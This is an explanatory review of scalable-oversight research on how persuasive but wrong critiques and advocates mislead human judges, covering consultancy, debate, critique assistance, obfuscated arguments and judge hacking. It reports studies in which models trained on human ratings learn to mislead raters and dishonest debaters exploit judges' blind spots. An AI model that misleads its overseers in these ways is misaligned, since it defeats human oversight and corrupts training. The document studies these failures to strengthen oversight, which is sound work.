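# When persuasive but wrong critiques mislead human judges

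## What a misleading critique is and how its effect is measured

People who check an AI system's work often have help from a critic (another person or, increasingly, another AI model) that points out errors and omissions. The person checking the work, called the judge, then gives the final verdict. A critique is misleading if it moves the judge towards a wrong verdict. It may be false, as when a critic reports a bug that the code does not contain, or it may report a true fact that does not support the conclusion it suggests. Research on this problem is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check alone.

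The need for such help comes largely from the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that existing methods of aligning AI still depend on human feedback. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, training rewards answers for looking correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that when raters had only a few minutes for each answer, training made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks.

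Researchers introduced critics to help human evaluators find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, reasoning that confirming a flaw someone has already pointed out takes less effort than finding it. Two years later, another OpenAI team, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They also warned that critics invent bugs, and that an invented bug could lead a reviewer into a mistake the reviewer would not have made alone. Much of the later work starts from this warning.

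### Judges, critics and two kinds of error

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether their forty-page lease lets them leave early. The chatbot answers that they can leave after six months with two months' notice. A second model, the critic, objects that clause 14 forbids leaving during the first year. The tenant is the judge, and must decide whether to rely on the chatbot's answer without having time to read the lease.

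Perhaps the chatbot was right, because clause 14 applies only to business tenants. A tenant who believes the critic then rejects a sound answer, which is a false alarm. Perhaps the chatbot was wrong and the tenant relies on it anyway, which is a miss. A critic can bring about a miss too, for instance by complaining only about the wording and so leaving the impression that nothing worse is there. And the critic might have written, quite accurately, that clause 9 lets the landlord keep the deposit if there is damage. That is true and a little alarming, and it has no bearing on whether the tenant can leave. (Papers on AI oversight often use "false positive" for accepting a wrong answer. That is a miss, not a false alarm.)

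The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in training, a miss teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds a reward from good work. For the tenant, a false alarm may well be the worse error, since it could mean months of unnecessary rent.

A judge also has some degree of certainty, and a critique can distort that without changing the verdict. The tenant might go from 95% sure of a correct answer to 55% sure and still accept it. Calibration is the match between how sure judges say they are and how often they are right: if the tenant is 80% sure on each of many such questions, about 80% of those verdicts should be correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, measured it by sorting verdicts into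 bands of stated confidence ten percentage points wide and comparing each band with the share of correct verdicts in it. They also ranked their judges by a score that makes honesty about doubt the best policy. Leaving aside a small charge for each extra round of argument, the score is

log₂(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer. A judge who stays at 50% scores −1. Putting 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one about −3.3, so confident error costs far more than confident success gains.

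### Why a count of flaws is not enough

Suppose the tenant marks one problem in the chatbot's answer when working alone and three with the critic's help. The count is three whether the critic found two real flaws or talked the tenant into two imaginary ones. Saunders and colleagues had this problem with their own data. Evaluators who saw up to eight model-written critiques of a summary marked more flaws and gave lower ratings, but the team acknowledged that such numbers cannot distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from "a misleading critique of a valid answer".

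Adding more people does not obviously help, because they may be no better able to check. In an earlier attempt, Saunders and colleagues asked evaluators to compare answers and treated the pooled opinion of five unassisted people as the truth. Any improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise, the labelling was laborious, and the team abandoned the set-up. More labelling also cannot correct a panel's judgement if all five members are misled by the same thing.

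Researchers need a source of truth that is independent of the judge. The simplest is a task with an answer key, such as reading-comprehension questions, programs that come with tests, or logic puzzles, so that each verdict can be marked right or wrong. But people most need a critic for tasks that have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues, who worked with code and logic puzzles, treat it as a hypothesis that their findings extend to work that is harder to check.

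When there is no answer key, researchers can plant the flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues asked people who had written honest summaries to also write deliberately misleading ones, each with a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to spot. The writers recorded each flaw in advance, then later checked whether evaluators had found it and judged whether the evaluators' other complaints were valid. Evaluators found the recorded flaw more often with critiques than without. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also given a critic model and asked to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. People who later compared critiques of that code agreed with one another more often when they could see the bug's description. McAleese and colleagues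 found that the planted bugs were, on average, harder to spot and more severe than bugs raters had caught in ordinary use, and they name the mismatch with natural errors as a key limitation.

A test with planted flaws can measure how often reviewers miss errors, but measuring false alarms also requires answers known to be sound, which many tests lack. McAleese and colleagues report results on two collections of code, both containing only programs with known bugs. They could count invented bugs in the critiques, but could not measure how often these would lead a reviewer to reject correct code. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, measures both misses and false alarms by mixing planted errors with correct AI outputs. Its experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They were checking an AI panel's assessments rather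 than critiques of an answer, but a test of critics needs the same mix. The experts often recognised a bad output but left their own rating unchanged, so tests need to measure whether people notice an error separately from whether they act on it.

Even when the correct answers are known, average accuracy can hide a critic's effect. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions about leases correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is right 80 times. If a critic then leads the judge to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones, the judge is still right 80 times, but misses (wrong answers accepted) have fallen from 20 to 10 and false alarms (right answers rejected) have risen from 0 to 10. Splitting results by whether the advocate was right reveals these changes, and Michael and colleagues do this for their consultants. Elasky and colleagues address the same problem by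 computing separate scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" and averaging them with equal weight, because a judge who always gives the same verdict can score well on plain accuracy.

### Three experimental designs

In **consultancy**, an adviser argues for one of two possible answers without an opponent, and the judge can ask questions. The adviser is equally likely to be assigned the right answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues introduced the design as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the adviser tries to deceive the judge half of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser picks its own answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that the model acting as adviser favoured the right answer on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Open consultancy is closer to real use,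 but it gives researchers few cases in which the adviser argues for the wrong answer.

In **debate**, two advocates argue before the same judge, one for each answer. They speak over several rounds so that each can rebut the other's claims. Researchers have often run both consultancy and debate as hidden-text experiments, in which the advocates can read a source text but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

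In **critique assistance**, an evaluator receives a single answer together with written critiques of it, and rates the answer or lists its flaws. In Saunders and colleagues' study, the evaluator could adopt a model's critique with one click and then edit it. McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the reviewer's form with the critic's comments, which the reviewer kept, changed or deleted.

Consultancy resembles a very common situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. But that person hears a case for an answer, not a critique of one. In the lease example, a consultant would argue that the tenant must stay the full year and might never mention the chatbot's reply or say what is wrong with it. If there are only two answers, a consultant who wins with the wrong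 one has also made the judge reject the right one, and has done so unopposed, like a critic whose critique goes unanswered. It is still an inference that judges would respond the same way to a specific charge against a specific answer. They might find such a charge more alarming than a general case for the alternative, or easier to check.

Debate contains real attacks, and it is the design that can show whether a rebuttal helps. But when the judge of a two-answer debate is wrong, the same verdict accepts a flawed answer (a miss) and rejects a sound one (a false alarm), so debate results cannot show which error a critic would tend to cause. An assigned debater also cannot report that the answer is fine, as any honest reviewer could. Elasky and colleagues restored that option in a version where one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This is much closer to a real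 critique, although the judges were models rather than people.

Critique assistance is the design closest to practice, since its critiques are critiques in the ordinary sense. But in the main studies, evaluators mostly listed flaws and gave ratings, and they seldom gave a plain verdict to accept or reject. Nearly all the answers whose status was known were flawed. For both reasons, this design has produced the least direct evidence on false alarms. The designs with the clearest right-or-wrong verdicts study something related to critique rather than critique itself.

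### What accuracy has to beat

Whether a judge's accuracy after talking to an AI counts as good depends on the baseline. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. They were right on 55% of the questions before the conversation and 71% after it, while the model alone was right on 75%. The conversation therefore raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they would have scored four points higher by always taking the model's answer. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, similarly found that people combined with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

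The judge-alone baseline keeps researchers from crediting the critic with what the judge already knew. Some researchers measure it on separate questions or with separate people. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence level before and after the debate, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief about the topic. This made it possible to count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In a hidden-text experiment, the baseline is easy to beat because a judge without the text can do little more than guess, so Kenton and colleagues added a judge who reads the whole article.

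Consultancy is also a weak baseline, though debate studies have often used it as their main comparison. The consultant argues for the wrong answer on half of the questions, so a judge can be right exactly half of the time by always believing the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a better result for debate therefore partly shows that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side on half of the questions. They also show that accuracy can be high even when the judge checks nothing. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate.

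Their proposal is to measure how much better the truth fares than falsehood when each has the same advocate:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

*p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an advocate argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an advocate argue for that one. The two come from separate sessions and need not add up to one. The measure is the difference between their natural logarithms, so if a truthful advocate brings the judge to 0.8 and a lying one to 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes both advocates equally has a difference of zero, whatever the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues devised the measure for advocates of answers, but it is easily adapted to critics. Researchers can give the same judge a correct critique of a flawed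 answer and, in a separate session, a wrong critique of a sound one, then compare how strongly the judge believes each.

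## Theory: why a wrong critique can win, and what a reply must do

A critic can find nearly every flaw and still do more harm than good if it also objects to enough sound answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers from the lease chatbot are flawed, and the critic objects to 90% of the flawed answers and 30% of the sound ones, it makes 180 true objections and 240 false ones. A judge who believes every objection wrongly rejects 240 sound answers and accepts the 20 flawed ones the critic missed, for an accuracy of 74%. The judge would have scored 80% by ignoring the critic and accepting every answer.

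Now suppose someone replies to each objection before the judge decides, for instance by pointing out that clause 14 applies only to business tenants. The replies persuade the judge to drop 80% of the false objections and 20% of the true ones, and to accept the answer in those cases. False alarms fall to 48. Misses rise to 56, because the judge drops 36 true objections, but accuracy rises to 89.6%.

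The judge's accuracy improves because replies defeat 80% of false objections but only 20% of true ones. If replies defeated half of the true objections and half of the false ones, accuracy would be only 77%. If they defeated every objection, the judge would go back to accepting everything and be right 80% of the time, and no rate between half and all does better.

| What the judge does | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
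|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| Believes every objection | 240 | 20 | 74% |
| Hears replies that defeat 50% of all objections | 120 | 110 | 77% |
| Hears replies that defeat 80% of false and 20% of true objections | 48 | 56 | 89.6% |

In general, let *f* be the share of answers that are flawed. The critic objects to a share *h* of the flawed answers and a share *a* of the sound ones, and the replies defeat a share *t* of the true objections and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Then

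accuracy = (1 − *f*) + *f* *h* (1 − *t*) − (1 − *f*) *a* (1 − *w*).

The first term is the accuracy of accepting everything. The second adds the true objections that survive the replies, and the third subtracts the false objections that survive. The critic therefore improves accuracy only if more true objections than false ones survive. In the example, replies that defeat 20% of the true objections leave 144, so they must defeat more than 40% of the false ones to leave fewer than 144.

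If *t* and *w* are equal, both groups shrink in the same proportion and the larger one stays larger. Such replies cannot turn a harmful critic into a useful one, and they make a good critic less useful. If the critic had objected to only 10% of the sound answers, a judge who believed it would have been right 90% of the time, and indiscriminate replies could only have lowered that towards 80%. With the original critic, indiscriminate replies do raise accuracy a little, but only because they lead the judge to ignore bad advice. So a study that finds fewer false alarms after a reply has not shown that replies defeat wrong objections more often than true ones. It must also count the true objections that the replies defeated.

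The share of flawed answers matters too. If only 50 of the 1,000 are flawed, the same critic and the same good replies produce 57 false alarms and 14 misses, or 92.9% accuracy, against 95% for accepting every answer. The critic and replies prevent 36 misses but add 57 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a false alarm.

Nothing guarantees a gap between *w* and *t*. If a model is rewarded whenever judges accept its answers, training reinforces successful defences of flawed answers as much as those of sound ones. Its replies can favour the truth only if sound answers are easier to defend than flawed ones.

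### The assumption that lies are easy to refute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents by having them argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to sustain, because agents are rewarded for winning and nothing else in the game favours honesty. Nobody assigns an agent to lie, and both may give the same answer. If the assumption holds, a lying agent loses to an opponent who exposes it, and training should push both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but if lies are easier to sustain, the same training makes agents better at lying.

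Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Bob needs only one sentence to defeat this misleading critique, but a judge who stopped listening before he replied would have chosen wrongly. Irving and colleagues would therefore let the debate run until one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. If each new statement still changes that opinion at the end, the debate is not working.

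The assumption favors a single reply when the critic's objection is false, because the reply is then the refutation. But a reply that denies a true objection is itself a lie, and the critic needs another turn to refute it. A format that gives the defender the last word therefore protects better against false alarms than against misses.

The theoretical support for the assumption comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half of the range must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits it in two, and they continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems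 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to attack.

They also ran a small experiment in which the debaters could mislead the judge but could not misreport a pixel. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, argued for different labels and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge chose the correct label on 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater no longer had to name a false digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Most of the false labels that won were 8 or 9, probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been lit. A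 reply to a written critique plausibly also has its best chance when the critic has committed to a definite charge and the person replying can show the judge that something is absent.

Irving and colleagues add that the two sides must be about equally strong, since a much stronger agent may lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides meets this condition. The judge must also accept that exposing one false point is enough to win. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unnatural, and that a judge who has seen a weak point refuted will still believe a more emotive one. In the original proposal, a debater caught lying lost automatically, but Michael and colleagues dropped this rule in their experiments.

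A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a skewed picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal model in which a debater slants its statements too slightly to lose the debate. The slant conveys information to the judge about a matter that is not in dispute, and the amount conveyed can grow with every round.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

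In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem for the assumption. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on what Michael and colleagues describe as simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they also found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

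In the standard example, which again uses primes, Alice falsely claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and the security of some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that in a reasonable time. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim and losing.

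A critic can use the same method against a sound answer, for example by presenting sixty plausible steps that lead to the conclusion that a program will fail. The programmer may have good evidence that the program works and still be unable to identify the bad step. Michael and colleagues point out that in the original theory, a debater's failure to refute an argument could count as reliable proof of the other side's position. Obfuscated arguments make that inference unreliable. The judge could distrust every long argument that nobody has refuted, but that would mean distrusting true objections as well as false ones.

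One solution is to stop relying on the opponent to find the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a far more powerful dishonest opponent. But debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can check. For a large program, that means explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

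### A reply that estimates instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each one and does not have to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round.

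If Bob's probability for the chosen subclaim conflicts with what his next set of estimates implies, Alice is rewarded for having predicted the direction of the error correctly and penalised for having predicted it wrongly. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with human judgement instead. Alice also receives an opening reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is to be right, and Bob loses whatever she gains in the later rounds.

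Suppose Alice's case has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true and that they are not all true together. Alice challenges one of his figures as too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because the error is hidden from her as well as from Bob. In a code review, Bob would say where bugs are likely and ask for tests, and Alice would have to supply enough of them to make her case.

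This works only if an honest prover can break the argument into subclaims that she can answer, and if the argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number ρ, such that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a single error that is equally likely to be in any step gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always invalidates the conclusion. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug and a million for the 100-step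 argument.

An honest estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but it may also defeat one that is true. Defeating a true argument produces a false alarm when the prover is defending an answer, and a miss when the prover is a critic with a correct objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject a true argument than to accept a false one, and they suggest handling arguments such as mathematical proofs separately, with software that checks each step.

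They left open whether debate could do without stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) largely answers this for debates that break problems into parts. It gives a protocol and a matching limit that together show such debates can efficiently solve exactly the problems with low "fractional block sensitivity", the mathematical property that stability describes. The limit applies if the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. In the new protocol, the opponent still needs to know only which subclaims the conclusion depends on, not which one is false.

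These theorems do not carry over directly to a person reading a critique. The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which the 2026 revision corrects by redefining stability. The proof shows that a good and reasonably efficient estimator exists, but the proof's construction needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The bound on the estimator's computing also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor alone is about a billion. The guarantee is an average over many questions and concerns what debaters learn to do in training, so the judge may still get any particular dispute wrong.

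Even so, the protocol suggests a kind of reply missing from ordinary debate. Someone who cannot find the bad step in a long critique can estimate how doubtful each step is and challenge the critic to show that one of those estimates is unreasonable.

### Judges with predictable errors

All these protocols eventually reduce the dispute to something simple and rely on the judge to get it right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a critic's false charge matches something the judge already believes, a good reply may fail.

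Random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones because a protocol can ask again and average the answers, whereas systematic mistakes recur every time. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving discuss how to strengthen debate against systematic mistakes. The theory they describe can tolerate some systematic mistakes, as long as not too many are in unknown places.

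Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues. They argue that the crucial test is the judge's worst-case performance on the claims an adversary can steer the debate towards, rather than average performance.

As a rough illustration, suppose a judge is right about 95% of simple claims and always wrong about the other 5%. On claims picked at random, the judge's error rate is 5%. But a debater who can steer the dispute to any one of 20 claims needs only one that the judge gets wrong, and if the judge's errors are independent across claims, the chance that there is at least one is 64%. The debater doesn't need to understand the judge's weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes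 among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

As a remedy, Voudouris and colleagues propose a jury with varied members. Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote in 2018, along with giving more weight to better judges and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably. If three judges each have the 5% blind spot, and the blind spots are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of claims. The debater with 20 claims to choose from then has about a 14% chance of finding one that the jury gets wrong, down from 64% with a single judge.

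If the three judges share the same blind spot, using a jury doesn't help. A jury can even do worse than a single judge when a critique fools most people. Seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 87% of the time. If a persuasive critique lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

Jurors with different backgrounds may still make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly AI jurors' errors correlate, on a scale where 1 means they always err on the same cases. On one benchmark, juries made of copies of the same model scored between 0.66 and 0.97, depending on the model. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. This report has no comparable figure for people reading the same misleading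 critique, and the case for human juries depends on that figure.

Voudouris and colleagues also left open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk to one another, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury. Carro and colleagues took up these questions by testing juries that voted and juries that deliberated.

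## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Someone who asks an AI model about a contract they have not read has to rely on the parts the model quotes. Researchers put judges in the same position in hidden-text experiments. The main studies use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Its texts are about 5,000 words long, and most are old science-fiction stories, so a judge has little chance of already knowing the answer. Researchers still use this design. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), models debated QuALITY questions before a model judge that saw only the transcript.

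### Short arguments for both answers

The earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave its judges, 194 online workers, 90 seconds with the story for each question instead of hiding it. The researchers hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers, either the right one or a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. Each argument could run to 500 characters, plus up to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents whenever a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

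With the story alone, the workers chose correctly on 63 to 70% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised accuracy to between 72 and 74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68 and 72%.

Workers responded partly to features of the arguments that had nothing to do with truth. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although right and wrong arguments were about equally long. Each extra excerpt added 4.2 points. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Workers who mistrusted the arguments were not measurably more or less accurate than the others.

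Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the weaknesses in the other side's case. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by having new writers criticize the existing arguments.

In one story, an alien ship has trapped its human passengers, and the question asks what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer attacking the argument for the right answer called that argument deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and quoted the story to show that the ship was a trap. The ship is a trap, but that does not make its masters bounty hunters, so the objection gives no reason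 to change the verdict. The writer defending the right answer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

Sixteen judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group of 32, had up to five minutes with the story for each verdict. They gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the counterarguments, and they could abstain. A comparison group saw the excerpts from both rounds without the arguments. The payments made it worthwhile to abstain below 60% confidence at first, and below 75% in a later round.

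| Payment scheme | What the judge saw besides the story | First verdict: right / wrong | Second verdict: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| Abstain below 60% | Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | Excerpts | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | Excerpts and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

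The remaining verdicts were abstentions. Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Under the 60% scheme, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong, and less often confidently right, than judges who saw only excerpts. The stricter scheme removed most of that harm but led to many more abstentions.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the team rated a sample of the counterarguments out of ten, giving an average of 7.9 to those defending right answers and 7.1 to those defending wrong ones. At least 85% of the counterarguments on each side clearly responded to the opposing argument. But the team noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, and both sides had a fair case.

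### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, six of the researchers and a master's student. The team chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers with unlimited time had got right.

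Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted these verified quotes, so the judge knew they came word for word from the story. After each round, the judge could question the debaters. The judge also stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A consultant had twice as much space per turn, which kept the amount of material per round equal. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was right.

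Judges earned the score described earlier, log₂(*p*), minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who raises their confidence from 90% to 99% gains only 0.14 if the answer is right and loses another 3.3 if it is wrong, so this improves the expected score only if the judge would be right more than 96% of the time. Another round deducts only 0.05, so a judge at 90% should ask for one if it is likely to add two percentage points of confidence.

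| Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

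With human advocates, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). If the formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25, so this is not strong evidence on its own. The team also added consultancy partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed, although the difference remained just significant (p = 0.049) after they adjusted for who was judging. They estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

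The judges' average scores are less impressive than their accuracies. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every format except debate between people. The penalty for length explains only part of this. Consultancies with a person lasted four rounds on average, which lowered the score by at most 0.2, so the judges' probabilities alone would have scored no better than −1.04. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would have scored −0.83, so overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right about three times in four.

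Judges were better calibrated in debates between people, but not when they were most confident. Below 90% confidence, they were underconfident in those debates and overconfident in consultancies with a person. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every format. In debates between people, when judges were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right 88% of the time.

#### When the consultant was wrong

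Human consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Consultants were equally likely to defend the right or wrong answer, so the judges' average accuracy of 74% implies that they sided with honest consultants about 88% of the time. Adding an opponent, as in debates, cut the success rate of wrong advocates from 40% to 16%, but that of right advocates only from about 88% to 84%.

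In the earlier formula for replies, this corresponds to a *w* of about 60% and a *t* of about 5%, the kind of gap that makes replies useful. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 48 dishonest consultancies, so the true deception rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%, and because a debate differs from a consultancy in more than the presence of a reply.

As in the lease example, the gain also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If the same rates held for an adviser who was right more than about 86% of the time, a judge would do better hearing only that adviser than hearing a debate.

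#### Where the errors came from

Michael and colleagues read the transcripts of the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes of the error, often several per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and nobody else in the session could supply it. A dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence supporting the other answer could say there was none, so judges learned to ask for particular quotes to be extended or for evidence against the other answer.

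In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. These percentages are based on small counts, since each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts and the 33% represents eight debates.

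This pattern made the team hopeful about debate. It reasoned that better honest debaters should leave out less and that judges can learn to wait for another round, whereas better dishonest consultants should become harder to question. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the team acknowledged that its own debaters may not have found the strongest dishonest strategies.

With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate made no detectable difference: judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. The model, which is now several generations old, was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with the opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant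 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could recognize a clumsy lie but had no equally clear sign that a consultant was honest. An opponent could add little, since judges already rejected most of the wrong answers without one.

### Debates between more persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear advantage for debate with AI advocates. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn, the model drafted 16 arguments, and a second copy that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The selection used no information about which answer was right.

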